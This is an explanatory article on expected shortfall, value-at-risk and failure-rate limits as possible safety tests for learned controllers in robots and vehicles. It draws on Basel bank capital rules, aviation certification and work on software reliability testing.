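# Expected shortfall and other tail-risk limits as safety tests for machine-learned control systems

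## What expected shortfall measures and what a safety limit on it would say

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst small share of cases. The measure comes from finance, where regulators use it to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. Engineers now also apply it to robots and vehicles, and mostly call it conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Many of these machines run on a learned controller, which is software that has learned from data or trial and error how to choose the machine's actions, without an engineer writing the rules. Such a controller may complete thousands of trips without incident and then fail in a way that nobody foresaw, and reading its code seldom shows when it will fail. A regulator deciding whether to approve it must therefore rely largely on statistics from tests, and choose which statistic to put a limit on.

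In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) pose this problem through a fictional Robot Certification Agency that decides whether a robot may operate. Average cost is a poor guide for the agency because a car with a low average cost may still crash occasionally. The worst possible cost is also a poor guide because any car on the road could crash, so a rule against every possible crash would prohibit driving. ES lies between the two. It equals the average when the "tail" includes the whole distribution, and it approaches the worst case as the tail shrinks towards nothing.

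### Loss, failure rate and value-at-risk

Every measure discussed here starts from a loss, X, which is a number assigned to one run, trip or hour of operation, with higher numbers being worse. The loss may measure the harm done or how close the machine came to breaking a safety requirement. A failure rate is simpler because it is the probability of a defined failure per run, hour or mile, regardless of severity.

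Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest value z that a system's loss X exceeds in at most a share τ of cases, so that P(X > z) ≤ τ. The share τ is called the tail fraction, and the bank rule sets it at 2.5%. Majumdar and Pavone point out that requiring VaR to be at most zero is the same as requiring the probability of a positive loss to be at most τ. A VaR limit therefore limits the failure rate, where a failure is any loss above the threshold.

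Two controllers, A and B, drive the same trips. Controller A fails once in 1,000 trips, and each failure does harm of 10 on some agreed scale. Controller B fails equally often, but nine in ten of its failures do harm of 1 and the rest do harm of 200. All other trips have a loss of zero. The failure rate is the same for both, and VaR at τ = 0.0005 ranks them in the wrong order, at 10 for A and 1 for B. B's severe failures occur once in 10,000 trips, which is rarer than τ, so VaR would still be 1 if their harm were 200 million.

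Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example. One controller incurs a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other incurs a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a tail fraction of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so an agency that ranked controllers by VaR would pick the one that can incur the ten-billion cost.

### Averaging over the tail

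The usual formula for ES comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. In the notation used here it reads:

ES = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / τ }

Expected shortfall (ES) is the smallest value, over all levels z, of a sum of two terms. The first term is z, and the second is the average amount by which the loss X exceeds z, counting trips below z as zero, divided by τ. Raising z by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes P(X > z)/τ times that amount off the second, so the sum stops falling once the probability of exceeding z has dropped to τ. The value of z at that point is VaR. ES is therefore VaR plus a second term that is never negative, so it is never below VaR.

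For B at τ = 0.0005, setting z = 0 gives 41.8, z = 1 gives 40.8, and z = 2 gives 41.6, so the minimum is 40.8. Counting trips gives the same result. In 10,000 trips B should have about ten failures, one of them severe, and the worst 0.05% of trips are the worst five. Their average loss is (200 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 40.8. For A the worst five trips all have a loss of 10, so its ES is 10. A now ranks as safer than B, as most people would want.

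Many papers define ES as the average of losses at or above VaR, which is correct when losses vary continuously. Accident losses don't, because most trips have a loss of exactly zero and failures cluster at particular values. For B, the average of losses at or above VaR is 20.9, because it includes all ten failures, while the average of losses strictly above VaR is 200. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, resolve the ambiguity by counting only part of the probability at VaR, so that the tail contains exactly a share τ. Here that gives weight 0.8 to a loss of 1 and weight 0.2 to a loss of 200. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, likewise found that the competing definitions agree for continuous losses and can differ otherwise. A regulator who wrote the simple definition into a rule could badly understate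 ES. At τ = 0.025, for example, VaR is zero for both controllers, so every trip has a loss at or above VaR and the average is just the mean loss over all trips, a fortieth of the true ES.

Engineers sometimes use a stricter measure, entropic value-at-risk, which is never below ES. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum over z > 0 of ln(E[exp(zX)]/τ)/z. For B at τ = 0.0005, it is about 174, close to the worst case of 200.

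### Coherence

Many formulas would account for severity. Part of the case for choosing ES rests on *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which sets out four properties that a risk measure ought to have and calls a measure with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone apply these properties to robotics by supposing that a certification agency requires a deposit, equal to the measured risk, before a robot may operate.

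- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost c raises the deposit by exactly c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by the same factor multiplies the deposit by that factor.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

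Even the first property rules out some popular measures. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 against one with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse. A common way to penalise risk is to add the variance to the mean, but this gives the first controller the worse score, 3.75 against 3.4375, because its costs are more spread out.

VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose two delivery robots fail independently, each on 2% of days, and each failure causes harm of 10. At τ = 0.025, each robot has a VaR of zero because it fails less often than τ. Together they produce at least one failure on 3.96% of days, so their joint VaR is 10. A manufacturer whose robots fail a VaR limit as a pair could therefore pass it by submitting them one at a time. ES is 8 for each robot and about 10.2 for the pair, which is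 less than the sum of the separate figures, 16.

*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) applies the same property to the stages of a single machine's run, so the ES of the total cost is at most the sum of the ES of each stage's cost. An engineer can therefore bound the ES of the total by adding the bounds for each stage, though the result may be loose.

It is debatable how much weight coherence should carry. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question whether subadditivity suits low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot that incurs one penalty for tilting its torso and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. Coherence also does not single out ES, because the mean and the worst case are coherent too. The four properties therefore give a regulator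 good reason to avoid VaR, but less reason to choose ES over a limit on average harm.

### When failures are rarer than the tail fraction

That last comparison turns on how τ relates to the failure rate. Suppose that the loss is zero except in failures, that failures have positive losses, and that they occur with probability p no greater than τ. The probability of exceeding zero is then p, which is within τ, so VaR is zero and the minimum in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula lies at z = 0. Putting z = 0 into the formula leaves

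ES = E[X] / τ

Suppose only failures cause loss, and their probability p is no greater than τ, the tail fraction the regulator chose in advance. Expected shortfall (ES) is then the mean loss divided by τ, or p × s / τ, where s is the average harm of a failure. Two controllers with the same mean loss therefore have the same ES, even if one causes many bruises and the other a few deaths. A limit of c on ES is equivalent to a limit of cτ on the mean loss, and if every failure counts as a loss of 1, this is a limit on the failure rate.

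The two controllers show where the change occurs.

| Tail fraction τ | VaR of A | VaR of B | ES of A | ES of B | ES of B ÷ ES of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.836 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20.9 | 2.09 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 40.8 | 4.08 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 200 | 20 |

B's mean loss is 0.0209 per trip and A's is 0.01, a ratio of 2.09. The ratio of their ES values is also 2.09 for every τ down to 0.001, where the tail fraction equals the failure rate. In this range, ES ranks B as worse only because B's mean is worse. If B's severe failures had caused harm of 91 instead of 200, the two means would have been equal, and A and B would have had the same ES in each of the first three rows. Below τ = 0.001, the tail is too small to include all the failures, and ES begins to concentrate on the severe ones.

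The bank rule does not transfer easily to transport. A trading desk makes or loses money every day, so the worst 2.5% of its days contain a range of losses. A tolerable vehicle does no harm on nearly all its trips, so even the worst 2.5% consist mostly of zeros. If the loss measures only harm, ES adds information beyond the mean only when τ is about as small as the failure rate or smaller, which for a good controller is very small.

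### Graded losses and the safety margin

The alternative is to change the loss so that uneventful trips are also informative. A safety margin, which control papers often call robustness, measures how far a run stayed from breaking its safety requirement, and is negative if the run broke it. The loss is the margin with its sign reversed. Akella and colleagues give the example of a robot moving among obstacles whose positions it knows only roughly. Their loss is the negative of the robot's smallest distance to any obstacle, so closer approaches give larger losses. The worst 2.5% of runs are then those with the smallest margins, and ES differs from the mean even if no run ends in a collision.

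With a graded loss, if ES is at most zero, then VaR is also at most zero, so the probability of breaking the requirement is at most τ. The converse does not hold, because a controller can break its requirement with probability below τ and still have a positive ES if its violations are large.

Engineers who design structures express the difference as a buffered failure probability, the tail fraction at which ES just reaches the failure threshold. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits it into the ordinary failure probability and the probability of a near-failure, with the width of the near-failure band depending on how often and how badly the system fails. Capping ES at that threshold is equivalent to capping the buffered probability at τ. The buffered probability is the more conservative of the two, as *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) also notes. By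 a short calculation, it is about 2.7 times the ordinary one if the probability of exceeding a loss falls off exponentially, and four times if it falls off only as the inverse square of the loss. The buffered measure is therefore stricter for heavier tails, which is presumably what a safety regulator would want.

However, because ES is an average, runs with room to spare can offset violations within the tail. Suppose that, among the worst 1% of runs, one in ten comes a metre closer than the required distance and the other nine stay half a metre beyond it. ES at τ = 0.01 is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35, so the controller passes a limit of zero although it breaks its requirement once in 1,000 runs. The limit guarantees only that the violation rate is no more than τ. A regulator who needs a rate of one in ten million cannot get it from a limit of zero at τ = 0.01 without a further argument about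 the shape of the tail. Distance also doesn't measure harm, since a scrape at walking pace and a collision at speed can have the same margin. How well narrow margins predict injuries is an empirical question that has to be settled separately for each kind of machine.

### The parts of a limit

A usable limit might require that, over trips drawn from the approved conditions, the average harm in the worst 0.05% of trips be at most 15, with 95% confidence. A meets this limit with an average of 10, but B exceeds it with 40.8. The limit specifies six things, and changing any of them can change whether a system passes.

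The regulator must first choose the loss scale. Majumdar and Pavone ask for costs in money, so that the result is meaningful outside the laboratory. Multiplying every loss by ten does not change the test result if the threshold is also multiplied by ten, but changing the relative weights of the losses can. If the regulator had scored B's severe failure at 50 instead of 200, B's ES would have been 10.8, and B would have passed.

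The unit of exposure may be a trip, an hour or a year, and it determines whether failures are rarer than τ. Measured per trip at τ = 0.025, A and B have an ES of 0.4 and 0.836, which adds no information beyond their means. If the unit is instead a block of 100 independent trips, almost one block in ten contains a failure, and at the same τ the ES is about 12 for A and about 81 for B. The longer unit makes ES informative again, but the same test programme yields a hundredth as many observations. The result can also depend on when the policy is judged. Majumdar and Pavone describe a planning problem in which the same policy breaks an ES limit when judged at the outset but meets it when judged a step later, whatever happened in that step.

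The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system may work, together with how often each occurs. ES gives some protection if those frequencies are wrong. Like every coherent measure, ES equals the highest average loss over a set of alternative probabilities. For ES, the set contains every reweighting that makes no outcome more than 1/τ times as likely as before. At τ = 0.025, the average loss would not exceed the ES even if the dangerous conditions became 40 times as common as in the approved domain. ES gives no protection against conditions that the domain leaves out, such as snow for a car that regulators approved only for dry roads, because their probability is zero under every reweighting.

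The tail fraction τ and the threshold have to be set together, because a small τ alone does not show that a limit is strict. If the loss is zero outside failures and failures are rarer than τ, the requirement depends only on the product of τ and the threshold. Halving τ while doubling the threshold then leaves the requirement unchanged, as long as τ stays above the failure rate.

The last part of the limit is a confidence level, which is needed because nobody observes the true ES. A regulator would compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound, a figure computed from test data that lies above the true value with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The raw average of the worst test trips is not an adequate substitute, because a test of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing none of B's severe failures, in which case the measured ES would be at most 1.

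## The bank capital rule that uses expected shortfall

The main regulatory use of ES is in bank capital rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisory authorities, writes minimum standards that its members put into national law. Its current standard for trading losses, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), requires a bank with a higher ES to hold more capital but sets no limit on ES. The pass/fail tests apply to the model the bank uses to calculate ES, and most of them use VaR.

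### From 99% VaR to 97.5% ES

The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital to absorb their trading losses. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), this led the Committee to adopt a new standard in January 2016, which it revised in January 2019. The old standard used 99% VaR. Banks name a measure by the share of cases below the threshold, so 99% VaR has a tail fraction τ of 0.01, and 97.5% ES has a τ of 0.025.

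VaR does not reflect the size of the rarest losses, so a trader can exploit a VaR rule by selling protection against events with a probability just below 1%. The trader collects a premium almost every day, and only ES includes the loss that occurs when the event happens.

The Committee lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5% when it replaced VaR with ES, so that the switch alone would not raise capital much for an ordinary portfolio. If losses follow a normal distribution, 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and 97.5% ES is 2.34. The gap is larger when the tail is heavier. By a short calculation, ES is 2% above VaR if the probability of exceeding a loss falls exponentially, and 26% above it if the probability falls with the inverse square of the loss.

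### How a bank calculates the charge

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank calculates ES every day, both for each desk that uses a model and for all those desks combined. It may simulate losses from past market movements or from random draws, if its supervisor accepts the method. The bank first calculates ES for losses over ten days, then scales it up for positions that would take longer to sell. The horizons range from 10 days for the shares of large companies to 120 days for some credit instruments. Scaling follows the square root of time, so a portfolio exposed only to the credit spreads of high-yield corporate bonds, which have a 60-day horizon, has an ES about 2.4 times its ten-day figure.

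Data from a calm year would make almost any portfolio look safe. The bank must therefore search a history that reaches back at least to 2007 for the 12 months in which its present portfolio would have done worst, and calculate ES for that period. Many of today's instruments had no price in 2007, so the bank uses a reduced set of risk factors, which are the interest rates, share prices and other market variables that drive the value of its positions. It then corrects for the factors it left out:

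ES = ES(reduced set, stress) × max{1, ES(full set, now) / ES(reduced set, now)}

Suppose the reduced set gives an ES of 80 million in the stress period and 40 million now, and the full set gives 50 million now. The stressed ES is then 80 × 50/40 = 100 million. The Committee requires the reduced set's current ES to be at least 75% of the full set's, on average over 12 weeks, and here it is 80%.

The stressed figure still comes from few observations. A year has about 250 trading days, and 2.5% of 250 is 6.25, so a bank that simulates from one year of history averages the six worst outcomes and a quarter of the seventh-worst. The Committee also lets the ten-day windows overlap. A single bad week of five trading days lies wholly inside six windows, so it could account for almost all of the average.

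ES is subadditive, so a bank that pools its interest-rate, equity, currency, commodity and credit risks gets a lower figure than the sum of the separate ones. The Committee does not fully trust the correlations that produce this reduction, so it sets the charge halfway between the pooled figure and the sum. The bank then holds capital equal to the larger of the latest charge and at least 1.5 times the average charge over the previous 60 days.

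Some risk factors have too few real prices for a bank to model them. The Committee keeps these out of the ES model and requires a separate stress scenario for each. The scenario must be at least as prudent as the ES calibration and have a horizon of at least 20 days. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. Missing data therefore usually cost the bank money, which gives it a reason to collect more.

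The Committee kept VaR, at 99.9% over one year, for the risk that bond issuers and other debtors default. Losses should exceed this figure in only one year in a thousand, and the Committee accepts that standard backtests cannot robustly validate a model of such rare events. Banks must rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenario analyses, and may not limit these to past events. Default is the trading-book risk most like a rare machine failure, and the only one for which the Committee abandoned direct statistical testing.

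### Counting VaR exceptions

To use its own model, a bank must pass a backtest at two levels. For the bank as a whole, the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires the bank to compare each day's loss with the 99% VaR that the model forecast for that day. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the forecast or if either figure is unavailable. The bank counts exceptions over 250 trading days, once using its actual losses and once using the hypothetical losses it would have made by holding the previous day's closing positions unchanged, and the higher count decides the result.

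An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and reaches 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also withdraw the model. The first increase, from 1.5 to 1.70, roughly corrects for a VaR that is too low. With five exceptions in 250 days, the model's VaR appears to cover only 98% of days, and for normally distributed losses a 98% VaR has to rise by about 13% to cover 99%.

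The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* includes the binomial probabilities that these zones are based on. The table below rearranges them to show how often a model with a given true exception rate falls in each zone.

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
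| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. At three times the intended rate, a model does so in about one test in eight, even though its VaR is about a fifth too low if losses are normally distributed. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but also reject more accurate ones. If one exception were enough to fail, 92% of accurate models would be rejected. The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both errors low, so it chose three zones.

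The amber zone leaves room for judgement. Under the Basel Committee's 2019 *Application guidance*, an earlier version of the standard, a bank with five to nine exceptions should expect a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is fundamentally sound. The Committee preferred a limited test to a purely judgemental standard, or to one that gave banks no incentive to improve their models. It also noted that the calculation treats each day as independent. But a sudden change in market conditions can cause many exceptions at once.

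The limits are much looser for a single trading desk. A desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, within 12 months. According to the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times the expected rate, has about a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12. The limit of 30 adds little, because an accurate model should produce about six exceptions at 97.5%, and a desk would need nearly five times that many to have an even chance of failing.

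These tests count exceptions but ignore their size, the same flaw that led the Basel Committee to replace VaR. The Committee's own 2019 guidance regarded exceptions far above the forecast as more worrying than narrow ones. The backtest also uses a one-day VaR from current data, while capital depends on an ES over ten days or more in a past period of stress. That stressed ES does not predict what will happen next, so there is no outcome to compare it with. A good backtest result supports it only indirectly, by showing that the same model works in present conditions.

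### The attribution test and the fallback

A bank's risk model is usually a simplified version of the models its traders use to value their positions. The profit-and-loss attribution test checks how much the simplification matters. Each day the bank calculates each trading desk's hypothetical profit or loss twice, once with the traders' pricing models and once with the risk model. After 250 days it compares the two series using the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely they agree in ranking the days from worst to best, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

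A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. Any other desk is in the amber zone and faces a capital surcharge. Traders' models produce the hypothetical figure too, so neither series directly records what the bank earned. The test therefore compares a simple model with a detailed one, using real market data for both.

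The test can also fail a desk for being well hedged. Suppose that the desk's profit or loss and the risk model's daily pricing error are independent and normally distributed, and that the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the profit or loss has a standard deviation of 10, the error hardly affects the Spearman correlation. If the desk hedges until that standard deviation is also 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the desk is in the red zone, even though the model is no worse and the desk is much safer. The European Commission also observed that desks had failed the test for reasons not necessarily related to flaws in their models.

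A desk that fails either the backtest or the attribution test must use the standardised approach, which calculates capital with formulas and weights that the Basel Committee sets. The Committee requires every bank that uses models to calculate the standardised charge for all its desks, so the replacement figure is already available when a supervisor withdraws a model. A desk that has failed attribution can return to its model only when it is back in the green zone and has met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months.

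### Whether ES forecasts are testable

The Committee uses VaR to check an ES model partly because exceptions are easy to count. Critics of the change also objected on mathematical grounds. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that ES is not "elicitable", and some readers took this to mean that nobody could backtest it.

A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule, which penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known, has its lowest average penalty only at the true value. The mean is elicitable because squared error does this. VaR is also elicitable. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, VaR is the value of z that minimizes z + E[max(X − z, 0)]/τ, so z + max(X − z, 0)/τ can serve as the penalty for forecasting z. ES is the minimum value of that expression rather than the z that attains it.

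A small example proves that no other rule will work for ES alone. One portfolio loses 10 every day, and another loses 20 on 1.25% of days and nothing on the rest. At τ = 0.025, both have an ES of 10. If a coin toss decides each day which portfolio the bank holds, the bank loses 20 on 0.625% of days and 10 on 50% of days, so its ES is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5. Under a rule that gave the true ES the lowest average penalty, 10 would be the best forecast for each portfolio. The average penalty for the coin toss is the mean of the two portfolios' average penalties, so 10 would also be the best forecast there, although the true ES is 12.5.

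Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way round this by scoring VaR and ES together. For a positive ES, one rule of the kind they describe gives a forecast pair (v, e) the penalty

ln(e) + [v + max(X − v, 0)/τ] / e

For any e, the average penalty is lowest when v is the true VaR. The average of the square bracket is then the true ES, so the average penalty is ln(e) + ES/e, which is smallest when e equals ES. A supervisor can therefore rank two models that forecast the same losses. The ranking depends on both the VaR and ES forecasts, so a model with the better ES forecast can rank lower because its VaR forecast is worse.

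However, a supervisor mainly needs to know whether each bank's model is adequate, rather than how models rank. Scores from two banks are not comparable because their portfolios differ, and the better of two models may still be inadequate. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, argued that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one. One of their tests divides each loss that exceeded the VaR forecast by that day's ES forecast, then adds up the results. If the model is right, the expected total over T days is Tτ. The total rises if exceptions are more frequent or larger than forecast, so the test measures severity as well as frequency, unlike the Basel count.

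The test is sound, but it has little power over 250 days, which contain only 6.25 tail days on average. At the critical value that Acerbi and Szekely propose for a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model, tail losses can total nearly 70% more than the bank forecast without failing the test. The shortage of tail observations is an obstacle to a limit on ES, but elicitability is not. The same shortage affects any test of the tail, including the VaR count.

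### Adoption at the end of 2026

Few banks have wanted to use the ES model. ISDA (2024), the derivatives industry's trade association, reported that many banks with internal models under the previous rules planned to move entirely to the standardised approach. Those that meant to keep models planned to use them for 15–40% of the trading book, compared with an average of 85% before. *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models* reported that a study by ISDA and the consultancy EY had found at least ten banks worldwide that intended to apply for permission to use models. *No Canadian banks using internal models as FRTB kicks in* reported that all five of Canada's largest banks used the standardised approach when the rules took effect there, though one still planned to adopt a model. Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that the Swiss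 bank UBS also chose the standardised approach.

Few banks use the models, partly because of the calculations involved. A bank could need up to 63 separate ES calculations a day if its supervisor wanted every component daily, though the Committee generally accepts weekly updates for some of them. The penalties for scarce data are also heavy. The European Commission described worldwide adoption of the models as very limited and noted a circular problem. Because so few banks use them, outside vendors have had little reason to build the shared price databases that would let banks treat more risk factors as modellable.

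Regulators have responded by making the model route easier. In the United States, where the FRTB is not yet in force, the banking agencies published a proposal in March 2026 that would replace VaR with ES. Under the proposal, the standardised approach is the default, and a bank may use models only with supervisory approval for each desk, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). *Navigating the Basel Endgame with Atoti FRTB* (Horril, 2026), written for a vendor of risk software, reports that the proposal would also cap the model-based charge at the standardised one, require fewer price observations and simplify the attribution test. The Federal Reserve Board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

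The European Union has postponed its version of the rule twice and now plans to apply it from January 2027. In June 2026 the Commission adopted three years of relief, during which the attribution test is used only for monitoring and does not affect capital. Banks may also calculate the model figures weekly instead of daily, need fewer observations to model a risk factor, and can apply a multiplier that offsets any rise in their total charge. By October this relief had done little to encourage the use of models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). The Commission is also preparing permanent changes. Its adviser, the European Banking Authority, held a workshop in mid-October on changing the attribution test and the default charge (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*). Risk managers expect the use of models to increase only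 slightly, even after an American-style reform (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

In the United Kingdom, the standardised approach is due to apply from 2027 and the models from 2028. The British regulator has proposed easier model rules to encourage banks to use models, according to *FRTB regulation* (Pithia and Lagan, 2026).

Banks were choosing between whole packages of capital charges, data requirements and tests, so the low uptake does not show that ES is a poor measure. It does show that a statistical route to approval can go largely unused when it is optional and demanding and the alternative is a simple formula. Capping the model charge at the standardised one would add a selection effect, since a bank would gain from a model only on desks where it produced the lower charge. The model may produce a lower charge on those desks because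 it is more accurate or because it misses a risk.

### Trading losses and machine failures

A bank has two advantages over the maker of a learned controller. It sees a profit or loss on every desk on every trading day, though only about six days a year fall in the 2.5% tail. It can also calculate what today's portfolio would have lost in 2008, because market prices then did not depend on what the bank holds now. Old driving records are less useful for a new controller. If it had braked where the earlier one did not, other drivers would have reacted differently, and the records do not show how.

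The wording of the bank rule would not transfer either. The Basel Committee defines ES as the average of the losses that exceed VaR, which gives too high a value when most losses are zero. For controller B at τ = 0.025, it gives 20.9 instead of 0.836, or 25 times the correct value.

The figure also serves a different purpose in banking, where it sets the capital that a bank holds to pay for losses after they happen. A supervisor can therefore accept a risky portfolio if the bank holds enough capital. A vehicle regulator wants to prevent the harm, and needs a threshold that the Basel standard doesn't supply. The attribution test and the standing fallback are easier to transfer. The attribution test could be used to check a simulator against the real machine, and the fallback could be a simpler mode of operation that the regulator has already approved.

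## Failure-rate limits for aircraft and automated cars, and the testing they require

Transport regulators set thresholds on failure rates instead of expected shortfall. Aviation has the most developed system. An aircraft maker sorts possible failures by severity and must argue that each one stays below the maximum probability for its class, which for the worst class is about one in a billion per flight hour. No test programme can confirm a rate that low, so the argument depends on how engineers designed and built the aircraft. Regulators of automated cars have mostly avoided fixed numbers, although an international standard gives carmakers a formula for how far to test-drive a car before release.

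### Severity classes in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large aeroplanes. Its guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), divides "failure conditions" into five classes. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of a stall warning, and may have several causes. One class has no effect on safety and no failure-rate limit. The table below lists the other four, and its last column uses the zero-failure formula derived later in this section.

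| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or an overloaded crew | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

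The limits are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to twice the limit for a major failure condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

Under a separate rule, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore add backups, so that a catastrophe takes at least two failures. If a backup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the main component fails once in a million hours, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Manufacturers can thus argue for a rate too low to observe by measuring more common component failures and multiplying the probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA expects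 manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire, a maintenance mistake or a design error in both components.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of one in a billion using a target of one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept the values that engineers derived for Concorde, and warns that they are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to crew or maintenance errors. For evacuation equipment, where the circumstances vary too much to calculate a probability, it requires particular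 design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### Why testing cannot confirm one in a billion

Multiplying component failure rates works for parts that wear out or break, but software does neither. A programming fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs arrive. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a documented process in which engineers write requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify the design against them. The process must be more rigorous where a malfunction would have worse effects.

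Two papers published in 1993 explain why testing could not show that software meets such a strict limit. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, a requirement ten times as strict as the FAA's hourly figure. Testers would wait 10 billion hours on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. If the system received only one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait with a single copy would be about 16 months. Flight controls, however, process ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot run them much faster than real time.

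Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester may conclude from a perfect record. If the tester starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving a million more. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion. A tester with stronger prior beliefs could be satisfied after fewer hours, but most of the confidence would come from those beliefs rather than the test.

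Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, by the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure, and by the 130th it was about 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only if the new version runs for a long time.

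The requirement is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 10% chance of occurring in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so if the limit on each were much looser, the fleet would probably have accidents.

Engineers avoid the testing problem for aircraft hardware by using backups, and they have tried the same with software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million executions, the system failure rate would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the versions failed independently. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed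 a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail.

Testing cannot establish that two versions fail independently at the level required. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that both fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

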